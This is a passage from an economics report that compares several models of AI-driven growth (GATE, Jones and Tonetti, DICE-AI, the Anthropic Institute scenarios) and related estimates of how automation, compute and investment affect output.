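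Bottlenecks could remain even after AI takes over every human task. Aghion and colleagues compare computers, whose speed has risen by a factor of about 10¹¹ since the Second World War, with power plants, whose efficiency has improved modestly and is limited by thermodynamics. If energy conversion is essential and can hardly improve, abundant intelligence raises output only as far as the economy can build more power plants.

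Growth can be explosive even if the loop is not hyperbolic. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that rapid automation could raise output enough to produce a temporary surge. At σ = 0.5, making 95 percent of the economy infinitely productive would raise output 20-fold. If that gain came over ten years, output would grow by an average of 35 percent a year before growth slowed again.

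## What simulations over several decades show

The strength of the feedback between output and compute determines whether growth accelerates, but estimating when requires a full simulation. Two detailed simulations differ by decades on the timing. In *GATE*, world output grows 23 percent a year as early as 2027. In the slower of two projections by Jones and Tonetti, US income per person still grows only 2.5 percent a year in 2075.

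### GATE's default run

In GATE, investment decisions are made by a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who controls the whole economy and tries to maximize people's consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption. From 2025 on, the planner divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware, and research on hardware and software. In the default run, the planner knows in advance how much compute AI will need for every task.

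As automation raises output in GATE, the planner reinvests part of the gain in compute, which allows further automation. GATE has no technological progress outside AI, so nearly all its growth comes from this loop.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that simulated growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and that it becomes explosive when the share reaches 50 to 70 percent. They had expected fast growth, but at a higher level of automation.

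A rough calculation shows why. Suppose digital workers are so plentiful that automated tasks no longer limit output, and that the people they displace move to the remaining tasks. Total labour input then grows at about

(fraction of the remaining human tasks automated per year) / (1 − σ)

Under GATE's rule, fivefold yearly growth in effective compute adds about 10 percentage points a year to the share of tasks that are automated. If that share is 30 percent, AI takes over about 14 percent of the remaining human tasks in a year. GATE sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.61, which makes the growth in labour input about 2.5 times that fraction, or 36 percent. With an exponent of two thirds on labour, output grows about 24 percent before firms add any capital.

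The same pace of automation has a much larger effect later. The table shows how total labour input rises from its level at GATE's starting share of 10 percent, again assuming digital workers are plentiful.

| Automated share | Labour input if displaced workers move to other tasks | Labour input if they stop working |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1 | 1 |
| 30 percent | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50 percent | 4.4 | 2.5 |
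| 70 percent | 16 | 5.4 |
| 90 percent | 264 | 29 |

Raising the share of tasks automated from 10 to 30 percent nearly doubles labour input, while raising it from 70 to 90 percent multiplies it by 16. By then, few tasks still hold back the rest, and all human workers are concentrated on them. Output in GATE rises less than these figures imply because digital workers for the hardest tasks need so much compute that they stay scarce for some time.

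The planner's optimal AI investment in 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. If ordinary investment continued at about a quarter of output, only about half would be left for consumption. Potlogea and Ho explain that spending this much can be worthwhile because it brings full automation sooner. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that would go to AI under full automation.

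GATE's steep adjustment costs also limit what the money buys. The sum is 125 times the $200 billion of yearly spending at the start of the simulation, but even if all of it went to hardware, firms could add capacity only about four times as fast as they did then.

### Adding obstacles

Potlogea and Ho call the default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely and say that GATE is meant for qualitative lessons. To see what might slow growth in the model, they switch on three optional obstacles.

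One assumption is that research spills over between developers. A developer whose discoveries also help its competitors captures only part of their value and therefore does too little research. Another is that investors are uncertain about AI and see a 50 percent chance that it will never be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks. The last is that workers never move to another task when AI takes over theirs. This last assumption is deliberately pessimistic and corresponds to the right-hand column of the table above.

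With all three obstacles, output grows 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation. The rough calculation also gives 12 percent if displaced workers stop working, which lowers the multiplier from 2.5 to 1.5, and lower investment slows automation to 7 percentage points a year.

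Research spillovers alone barely change initial investment, probably because research in GATE responds so weakly to spending that most of the money goes elsewhere. Adding investor uncertainty lowers initial investment from 24 to around 15 percent of output, or about $16 trillion. Lower values of σ also slow growth, but usually don't prevent a large acceleration.

GATE therefore still produces rapid growth under several changes that economists would expect to matter, but none of these changes alters its automation rule. In every version, the economy uses AI for a task as soon as doing so is profitable, and a finite amount of compute is enough for any task unless investors' fears turn out to be right. A model with these features will produce rapid growth under many settings, so the tests give little information about whether the features are realistic.

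### GATE's early years and the actual ones

Actual investment has been far below the planner's. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, six of the largest data-centre companies are on track to spend more than $700 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, about twice their record from the year before. The planner would have spent roughly 70 times as much as these companies did in 2025, or about 45 times as much with spillovers and uncertainty included. If the companies' spending kept doubling every year, it would pass $25 trillion in 2032.

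World output is growing about 3 percent a year. For GATE's forecast to come true, that rate would have to rise about sevenfold or more in 2027.

That forecast failed mainly because it was wrong about investment. GATE's growth follows from an investment boom that did not happen, so the slow growth of 2025 and 2026 does not test its prediction of what happens once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Nobody knows how close the economy is to that point.

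Potlogea and Ho are unsure why investors spend so much less than the planner. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, doubt that robots will become cheap enough for physical work, or assume that the future will resemble the past. GATE could also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho still take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, although they add that the harms of faster AI development count against this conclusion.

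The paper argued for more spending, and spending has since doubled. But companies would also spend this way in a bubble, so the increase doesn't show that the planner's reasoning is right.

### Criticisms from both sides

Sceptics object that GATE leaves out the time firms need to adopt a new technology and the robots needed for manual work. The model also leaves out market power. A company with few competitors might keep the price of digital workers high and supply fewer of them, whereas GATE's planner supplies as many as are worth their cost. GATE uses a planner partly so that its results don't depend on a guess about how competitive AI markets will be.

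Some AI researchers think GATE is far too conservative. Software in GATE can improve by several powers of ten in a year only if the whole economy grows at an absurd rate, such as 1,000 percent. GATE therefore rules out the software-only explosion that many of them expect. It also has no general technological progress, so it leaves out the new medicines, materials and production methods that AI might invent.

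Potlogea and Ho reply that criticism from both directions is a reason for moderate confidence. They also warn against adding one bottleneck after another until the model gives the answer its builders wanted. They think anyone who puts the chance of explosive growth this century below 1 percent or above 99 percent is probably miscalibrated.

That conclusion is modest enough to be plausible, but opposite criticisms don't necessarily cancel out. Slow adoption mostly affects the years after AI becomes capable of a task, so it matters for a forecast for 2027. A software explosion and AI-driven inventions would matter more once AI could do most research. Both sets of criticisms could be right if growth is slower than in GATE at first and faster later, which is roughly what Jones and Tonetti find.

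### Jones and Tonetti's flywheel

Jones and Tonetti's model has no planner and no separate stock of compute. Its starting point is a stock of ideas, Q, which grows according to

growth rate of Q = constant × R / Q³

R is research spending, a fixed share of output. The returns to research are one third, in line with the estimates for the US economy. A further 20 percent of output always goes to new capital, which includes computers and every other kind of machine.

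Ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. In the slower projection, one percent more ideas makes machines 4.1 percent better at their tasks and people only 0.5 percent better. Wages rise relative to the cost of using machines, so firms automate more tasks. The people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, output rises, and a fixed share of the extra output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel. Research also consists of tasks that firms can automate, so automation speeds up both production and research.

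The simulations use two values for the machine gap, which is how much faster machines improve at their tasks each year than people do at theirs. The first is 3.6 percentage points, the gap in US private business since 1950. The second is 9.5 points, the gap in the computer industry, applied to the whole economy. In both simulations, people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year, an assumption based on the modelers' judgment.

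The past provides no evidence about the hardest tasks, so each speed has three possible endings.

| What happens to the last tasks | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do all of them | Growth explodes, more than 75 years from now | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it (baseline) | Growth reaches 2.5 percent by 2075 and approaches 19 percent much later | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
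| People always have to do 3 percent | Growth rises for about 75 years, then falls to the slow rate at which people improve | Growth rises quickly, then falls to the same slow rate |

At the slower speed, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. In that case, whether machines can ever do the last few percent of tasks makes almost no difference this century, although it is decisive for the distant future.

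The effects on income are small at first. Jones and Tonetti write that income per person in 2060 will be 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. Even that date seems too early given their growth rates. If growth rises from 2.0 percent in 2020 to 2.5 percent in 2075, the gap would reach that size only around 2075.

Even permanent weak links leave a lot of room for growth. In the model, if people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, automation can still raise income per person to about 18 times its 2023 level before its contribution runs out. The same increase would take 145 years at 2 percent annual growth, which helps explain why this scenario looks like the others for so long.

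### Why the acceleration is slow

In the baseline ending, the capital share settles at about 36 percent, and a single number determines what eventually happens. Jones and Tonetti call it Φ, and it plays the same role as the loop gain in other models:

Φ = (1/3) × [0.5 + (s / (1 − s)) × θ]

The 1/3 is the returns to research. Inside the brackets, 0.5 is the effect of ideas on people, θ is the effect of ideas on machines, and s is the long-run capital share. Φ is 0.95 when θ is 4.13, as in the slower projection, and 2.06 when θ is 9.96, as in the faster one.

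If Φ is below 1, growth in income per person settles at

Φ × (population growth) / (1 − Φ)

With population growing 1 percent a year and Φ at 0.95, long-run growth is 19 percent a year, almost ten times today's rate, even though the projection looks like business as usual for the rest of the century. The projection is also very close to the threshold for an explosion. A long-run capital share of 38 percent instead of 36 would push Φ above 1, and the capital share in 2023 was 42 percent.

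Being so close to the threshold also makes the change slow, because each round of the feedback loop adds nearly as much as the last, and growth takes many rounds to settle at its new rate. Automation also takes time. If machines kept taking over the remaining human tasks at the historical pace, people would still do 8 percent of all tasks after 50 years.

The formula used for GATE above also applies here, because income per person eventually grows as fast as people's effective labour. At σ = 0.3, each percent of the remaining human tasks automated per year adds 1.43 percentage points to annual growth. For income per person to grow 10 percent a year, firms would have to automate almost 7 percent of those tasks every year, about four times the historical average. The flywheel speeds up automation, but only gradually, because the research that produces better machines still depends on people.

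In the faster projection, Φ is about 2 and growth starts at 4.2 percent. With these values, a simplified equation with only one growing quantity reaches infinity after about 23 years, while the full simulation takes about 40. In the full simulation, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, when income per person is about 2.4 times as high as it would be with constant growth. Jones and Tonetti attribute the difference in timing to weak links. Jones also argues in his essay on AI and the economy that growth accelerates substantially only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

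The simulation starts in 2020, but productivity growth has so far shown little sign of the doubling that the faster projection assumes at the outset. If the whole economy began to improve like the computer industry only now, income would become infinite in the mid-2060s instead of before 2060.

### Changes between drafts

Jones and Tonetti have revised these projections several times. According to Coey, output in an early draft was only 4 percent higher by 2040, and the explosion might become noticeable only after 2100. The figures above come from the March 2026 draft, which added the computer-industry comparison alongside the slower path. In Jones's slides from May, the slower path is almost the same, but the faster one accelerates more. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) describes a later draft in which growth on the faster path reaches 13 percent by 2040,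 up from almost 10 percent in the March draft.

That draft also used a σ of 0.2 instead of 0.3. A lower σ alone slows growth, so other inputs must have changed too. Another version, Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), came out in November. The slow start on the historical path has been stable since March, but the growth rates on the faster path depend heavily on details that Jones and Tonetti are still working out.

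### Where the two simulations part ways

| Assumption | GATE | Jones and Tonetti (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| σ between tasks | 0.61 | 0.3 |
| Starting automated share | 10 percent | 81 percent in 2023 |
| How compute grows | The planner buys chips and pays for research that improves them | Compute is part of capital, and new ideas improve all machines |
| Investment | The planner chooses it, knowing the payoff | Fixed shares of output go to capital and research |
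| Technological progress outside AI | None | Included in the stock of ideas |
| Hardest tasks | A finite amount of compute is enough | Three possible endings |
| Limits to growth | Maximum hardware and software efficiency, and waste heat | No limit on how good machines can become |

The starting shares are not directly comparable, because Jones and Tonetti also count tasks that machines took over long before computers. It is more useful to compare how quickly the remaining human tasks are automated. In GATE, when the automated share is 30 percent and rising by 10 percentage points a year, about 14 percent of the remaining tasks are automated per year. The historical average in Jones and Tonetti's data is 1.7 percent a year.

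The next table combines each pace with each value of σ and gives the resulting yearly growth in effective labour.

| Remaining human tasks automated per year | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 percent | 2.4 percent | 4.3 percent |
| 14 percent | 20 percent | 36 percent |

Changing σ alters growth by a factor of 1.8, while changing the pace of automation alters it by a factor of more than eight. Judging by the table, the pace of automation explains Jones's slow growth in the first decades better than a low σ, to which Bayesian Investor attributes almost all of it. Bayesian Investor also considers the pace of automation the most important assumption for the future.

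Over a longer period σ matters more, because it helps decide whether growth keeps accelerating. Jones and Tonetti show that Φ is roughly

(growth in people's productivity + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / (initial growth of output)

With their historical figures, this is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7) / 3, or about 1. If σ were 0.61 and nothing else changed, it would be 1.6, well into the explosive range. But other figures would have to change too, because a higher σ alone would make the model overstate past growth.

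Investment explains much of the difference in pace. GATE's planner anticipates the enormous value of full automation and spends heavily to reach it sooner, so investment jumps years before output does. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the shares of output that go to capital and research stay fixed, however profitable automation becomes. Actual behaviour lies between the two. Companies expecting future profits have raised AI spending much faster than output has grown, but only to about 1 percent of world output, compared with 24 percent in GATE.

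The two models also differ in the long run. GATE's economy grows fast at first but has an upper limit, because hardware, software and heat all cap effective compute. At the default values, the Earth could still support about 2 × 10¹⁸ digital workers on even the hardest task, more than 500 million for each person now working. Jones and Tonetti's economy starts slowly, but its machines can improve forever, so income can become infinite, which never happens in GATE.

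The evidence for each projected pace of automation is weak, but for different reasons. GATE derives its pace from a rule linking compute to task automation, and nobody has been able to test that rule over most of its range. Jones and Tonetti use a century of history, but they relied on a chatbot for the measurements. Bayesian Investor adds that their data series end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. Jones and Tonetti's slower projection fits growth through 2026 much better than GATE does. But it would fit just as well if AI were about to speed up automation, because on any of these paths, rapid growth begins only after machines start taking over the remaining tasks faster than before.

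### Energy and warming

Neither simulation includes the damage that a much larger economy could do to the climate. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds an AI sector to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. In DICE-AI, investment in AI raises productivity and lets capital do a larger share of tasks. AI capital causes more emissions per dollar than other capital because data centres use so much energy. AI also makes the rest of the economy somewhat cleaner and helps societies adapt to warming.

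Ye and her co-authors consider two futures with AI. In one, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and income per person grows 2.1 percent a year in the second half of the century. In the other, AI resembles a new industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1 percent in 2100. Without AI, growth slows to 1.8 percent by then. All the figures in the table are for scenarios in which climate policy stays weak.

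| | No AI | AI like earlier information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person in 2100 | 1.8 percent | 2.1 percent | 4.1 percent |
| Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes of CO₂) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming by 2100 | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's economic gains lost to climate costs | – | About a fifth | About a quarter |

AI raises emissions both through computing and by making the economy larger. In the information-technology case, computing adds 9.9 billion tonnes of emissions in 2100 and the larger economy adds 12.8 billion. In the industrial-revolution case, computing adds 40.4 billion and the larger economy 21.2 billion. AI's cleaner applications offset some of this in both cases. To offset all of it, they would have to cut the whole economy's carbon intensity by about 28 percent in the first case and 90 percent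 in the second.

Strict climate policy raises the optimal rate of AI investment in this model because less climate damage to the economy makes AI more profitable. Under weak policy, the optimal rate in 2100 is 3.3 percent of output in the information-technology case and 5.1 percent in the industrial-revolution case. If policy keeps warming below 2°C, the rates rise to 3.7 and 12.7 percent.

DICE-AI also has a planner who chooses AI investment, yet even the highest of these rates is about half of what GATE's planner would have spent in 2025. GATE's enormous investment therefore depends on how much growth AI is predicted to deliver, and how soon, as well as on having a planner.

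DICE-AI is less useful for judging whether energy could limit AI. It represents energy use through emissions per dollar of capital and has no separate energy sector, so a shortage of power cannot slow the growth of compute in the model. Its fastest case also stays far below explosive growth. At growth rates like GATE's, emissions would rise much faster unless the energy supply became cleaner at a similar rate.

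## The next ten years compared with the long run

A growth model can predict explosive growth in the long run but almost nothing unusual before 2035, so how much compute adds to output over the next ten years is a separate question from how much it adds in the long run. So far, most of compute's measurable effect on output has come from firms' spending to build it.

### What the build-out has added so far

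US investment in data centres and the equipment inside them runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate what GDP would have been without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending goes to imports, which count towards the output of the countries that make the chips, so only about 0.3 percent of GDP is spent on US output.

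The rise in AI companies' share prices has added a similar amount by encouraging spending. Together, the two effects have raised GDP by 0.6 percent and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

These are effects on the level of GDP. The boom began in mid-2024, so an effect of 0.3 percent comes to little more than a tenth of a percentage point of growth a year, and construction adds to growth only while it keeps increasing. On current trends, the extra investment will equal 1.6 percent of GDP by late 2026. If it then levels off, Furman expects GDP to be 0.45 percent higher at the end of 2028. If the investment grows by another half a percent of GDP each year, he expects GDP to be 0.7 percent higher. If the boom ended and the stock market gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year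 after. Furman stresses that these estimates come from only one model.

The simulation leaves out everything that the new computers produce. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve looked for the effect of that output in US data in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026). They conclude that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Carollo, Crane and colleagues nevertheless think large and lasting productivity gains are likely.

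AI's effects should be small at this stage. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of the work people do, and that firms used it for about 10 percent of that work, or 1.4 percent of all human work. With the cost savings they assume, the task formula gives a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent over more than two years, which is hard to detect in national statistics.

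### Two estimates from 2024

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu and the team of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula to forecast AI's effect on productivity over ten years, and their results differed tenfold. The formula applies Hulten's theorem to AI:

TFP gain = (share of GDP from tasks AI can affect) × (share of those tasks that are profitable to automate) × (cost saving) × (labour's share of costs)

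MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs side by side.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI can affect | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23 percent | 50 percent |
| Average cost saving | 27 percent | 40 percent |
| Labour's share of costs in those tasks | 53.5 percent | 57 percent |
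| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66 percent | 6.8 percent |

The gap comes from all four inputs combined. Aghion and Bunel's values are 3, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07 times as large as Acemoglu's, and the product of these ratios is about 10. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) also includes an estimate based on comparing AI with earlier technological revolutions. This gave 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, more than their version of the formula did.

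Compute does not appear in the formula, but it affects at least three of the inputs. Larger training runs increase the share of tasks that AI can affect, and cheaper inference increases both the share worth automating and the saving on each task. AI is getting cheaper so fast that estimates based on 2024 costs quickly go out of date. They are more useful for showing how much small differences in each input matter than for forecasting the 2030s.

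The formula also gives a one-time gain in the level of productivity. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of gain with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had it. Other technologies have longer-lasting effects on growth, such as the dynamo, which led to many further inventions, and the microscope, which improved research itself. A ten-year estimate can be correct about the one-time gain and still provide little information about these longer-lasting effects.

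Official forecasts lie between the two 2024 estimates or slightly above them. According to Export Finance Australia's *World—Artificial intelligence provides upside for growth and productivity*, the International Monetary Fund expects AI to add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to world growth in the near term and up to 0.8 points in the medium term.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and his co-authors built their model for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic. The model covers the US economy up to the start of 2030, and the inputs to the task formula can change every month. The share of work that AI can affect and the share of that work for which firms use AI both follow S-shaped curves. Two other inputs determine how often AI replaces a worker instead of helping one, and how many new human tasks appear for each task that AI takes over.

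The model has no separate equation for compute. Its single stock of capital includes chips, all other machines and buildings, so more inference capacity would count as more capital. A better-trained AI model would appear as a larger share of affected work or a larger cost saving. The modellers choose that share and saving directly, so the results do not show how much compute any scenario requires.

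| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work that AI can affect | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Cost saving when firms use AI | 26 percent | 36 percent | 55 percent |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
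| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
| GDP growth in the last year (2 percent without AI) | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | +2.3 percent | +13.8 percent | +56.3 percent |
| Labour's share of income (now 60 percent) | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios, which start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. The team also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what they expect from AI. When the team ran their answers through the model, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the path without AI, close to the substantial scenario.

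An approximate version of the equations shows where the growth comes from. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 percent of human work (30 percent times 40 percent) and lowers its cost by 0.45 in logarithms, which raises output per worker by 5.4 percent. Moving tasks from people to capital, after subtracting the new human tasks, leads firms to add capital and raises output by another 6.8 percent. Weak links lower output by 2.0 percent, because σ is 0.5 and the remaining human tasks hold back the automated ones. The higher price of capital lowers it by another 1.5 percent. The total is about 8.6 percent, slightly above the exact result. Extra capital, which includes the chips that run AI, therefore contributes at least as much as the direct cost savings.

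Faster research contributes very little by 2030. In the extreme scenario, research spending rises with GDP and is about a third higher than it would be without AI. If spending stayed that much higher, the stock of ideas would eventually be 10 percent larger, but by 2030 it is only 0.6 percent larger.

Even the eventual figure is probably too low. Korinek and colleagues leave out several forms of feedback between research and automation, so their model cannot produce hyperbolic growth. They describe their research effects as a likely lower bound. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that more than one outside reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress, while others considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment. Anthropic writes that this scenario would probably require AI that improves itself and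 rapid adoption by employers.

### When capital is scarce

A shortage of chips could hold back growth even if AI capabilities improved as quickly as the scenarios assume. Korinek and colleagues represent such limits with the elasticity of capital supply, the percentage by which the capital stock rises when the rent firms pay for it rises by one percent. Their default is 3, and the table shows how the 2030 results change with other values.

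| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP, substantial | GDP, extreme | Capital stock, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.4 percent | +21.3 percent | +33.5 percent | −9.2 percent |
| 3 (default) | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent | +56.3 percent | +9.7 percent |
| 6 | +9.1 percent | +37.2 percent | +67.1 percent | +18.3 percent |
| Unlimited supply at a constant rent | +10.0 percent | +43.3 percent | +82.2 percent | +30.1 percent |

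If the elasticity is 1, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario is a third smaller than in the default case, and the average wage falls instead of rising. Scarce capital earns a high rent, which comes out of the gains workers would otherwise receive.

Between the first and last rows of the table, the capital stock rises by 36 percent and GDP by 18 percent. The ratio of their logarithmic changes gives an elasticity of output to capital of about 0.54, compared with 0.4 before AI. The 0.54 estimate covers all kinds of capital, and the elasticity to compute alone would be much lower.

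The default value of 3 is fairly high for only a few years. Korinek and colleagues defend it by arguing that much of the new capital is compute, which investors around the world finance and firms can build in a year or two. That is reasonable for data centres, but chip factories take longer to build, and chips were already scarce in 2026. A lower value would be safer for a forecast that assumes very rapid automation, because firms would then need the most new capital.

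### The case for 4 to 5 percent

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They write that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they doubt that it will lead to double-digit GDP growth in that period.

One way to forecast growth is to estimate how rich a country will be and then calculate the growth rate that implies. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows 4.7 percent a year. One that grows 16.6 percent a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. Many people who find 15 percent growth plausible would hesitate to predict a tenfold rise in income by 2041. If growth starts near 2 percent and accelerates gradually, it must exceed 16.6 percent in the later years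 to produce the same tenfold rise.

Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion once capital replaces labour. They argue that it would require five conditions to hold together:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI can produce.
- Firms invest in the extra output and find buyers for it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
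- Automated research makes technology improve explosively.

The second condition covers several arguments about weak links. It fails if people spend their extra income on human services, goods that need scarce natural resources, or anything else that still takes people to produce.

Moll has also bet on the outcome, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Moll and Andrew Ho win if US GDP per person does not grow by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. They stake $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. The bet breaks even at a 20 percent chance of such growth, so both sides expect to gain if Moll and Ho think the chance is lower and their opponents think it is higher. The bet therefore commits Moll to much less than his article does, and growth of 10 percent would contradict the article but still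 win him the bet.

### Are all five conditions necessary?

Those who expect faster growth can reply that double-digit growth does not require every condition on the list. In Erdil and Besiroglu's (2023) model, building AI workers quickly can be enough, even if technology does not improve. Erdil and Besiroglu also examine nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth.

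The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario also reaches 15 percent without an explosion in general research, since the stock of ideas barely rises by 2030. It does not require automating the whole economy either, because people still do the physical work, but it does require AI itself to improve very quickly.

This effect is similar in size to the one in GATE, even though the two models differ in almost every other respect. Potlogea and Ho find that growth in GATE can pass 20 percent a year once AI does 30 percent of tasks. In the extreme scenario, AI also does 30 percent of human work at the start of 2030, up from 1.4 percent in mid-2026. The share rises by about 8 percentage points a year, compared with about 10 in GATE. If automation is this fast, a fairly conventional model gives double-digit growth. The main disagreement is therefore about the pace of automation, the first condition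 on Moll and Imas's list.

Growth at this rate could also last longer than a year or two. If AI eventually did all cognitive work at no cost, displaced workers moved to other jobs, and capital adjusted fully, output in the Anthropic Institute's model would be about seven times its level without AI. At the extreme scenario's 2030 growth rate, the economy would take another 12 or 13 years to reach that level. Further growth would depend on robots or faster research. This calculation goes beyond the period for which Korinek and colleagues designed the model, but it shows that cognitive automation alone could support a long boom without permanently raising the growth rate.

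People's beliefs about ordinary growth may matter as much as their beliefs about AI. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that different starting beliefs explain why AI insiders and economists remain far apart even when they have incentives to agree. Jones's view of US history illustrates an economist's starting point. As Conversable Economist summarises it, electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers transformed daily life over 150 years, yet growth stayed close to 2 percent. Maintaining that rate may have required a steady stream of such inventions. Someone who starts from this record needs strong evidence to expect 15 percent growth, but the record includes no technology that could do most human work, so it doesn't rule out such growth.

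### If compute grows more slowly

Slower compute growth would delay the AI capabilities on which the faster forecasts depend. Whitfill and colleagues estimate the delay with a model in which METR's time horizon is a power of effective training compute, and experimental compute is the only input to software research. In the long run, this gives

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

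where growth rates are in logarithms and γ is the elasticity of the time horizon to training compute. They estimate γ at about 0.45. With returns to software research (λ/β) of about 0.95, the time horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon.

OpenAI's compute grew 3.7-fold a year between 2022 and 2025. At that rate, the equation gives a time horizon that doubles roughly every seven months, which matches the observed trend. If compute growth fell to 1.53-fold a year, the rate once AI's share of spending stops rising, each doubling would take about 22 months.

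Whitfill et al. also use OpenAI's 2025 spending plan, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. On that path, AI that can complete month-long tasks half of the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for harder tasks because AI reaches the easier milestones before the slowdown begins.

The delays would be even longer if each increase in compute brought a smaller gain than the last. Data on individual model families show some sign of this. When Whitfill et al. allow for it, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

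Other assumptions make the forecast too pessimistic. The model assumes that extra researchers, whether human or AI, cannot speed up software progress, which rules out a software-only acceleration. Adding human researchers changes little, since halving compute growth would still slow the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent. But AI that designs better experiments could achieve more with the same chips. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, predicts that more investment in algorithms will partly offset a compute slowdown, and that AI will automate a substantial amount of AI research once its time horizon reaches tens of hours. The spending plan is also more than a year old, and the largest data-centre companies have roughly doubled their investment since then.

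The effect on GDP before 2030 would be smaller than the effect on capabilities. In the substantial scenario, if a slowdown halved the rise in the share of work that AI can affect, that share would reach 22 percent instead of 30. The task formula then gives a TFP gain of 2.4 percent instead of 3.2, which is a quarter less, because firms would still be adopting the AI that already exists. Most of the effect on GDP would come later, when growth depends on tasks that AI cannot yet do.

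### Elasticity and compute growth over time

Compute growth is fastest now, while the elasticity of output to compute is still very low. Over time, the first is likely to fall and the second may rise. How much compute adds to growth depends on both:

growth factor of output = (growth factor of compute) ^ (elasticity of output to compute)

The table below is this report's own arithmetic and not a published forecast.

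| Period | Elasticity of output to compute | Growth of raw compute per year | Output growth from compute per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next five years | 0.02 | 100 percent | 1.4 percent | About 40 percent |
| Middle period (roughly years 6 to 20) | 0.15 | 36 percent | 4.7 percent | About 70 percent |
| Long run | 0.9 | 10 percent | 9.0 percent | About 90 percent |

An elasticity of 0.02 for the next five years is twice the share of world output that now goes to AI compute. It also matches the substantial scenario, in which capital's share of income rises by about four percentage points by 2030 and so averages about two points above its starting level over the period. Doubling compute each year is slower than the current 2.5-fold annual growth but faster than the 1.8-fold growth implied by Van Nieuwerburgh's investment projection.

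In the middle period, the elasticity is 0.15, which is how much capital's share rises in the extreme scenario, but this shift is assumed to take longer. Compute grows 36 percent a year because AI's share of spending is stable and hardware improves at its long-run pace. In the first two periods, everything other than compute adds 2 percent a year to output.

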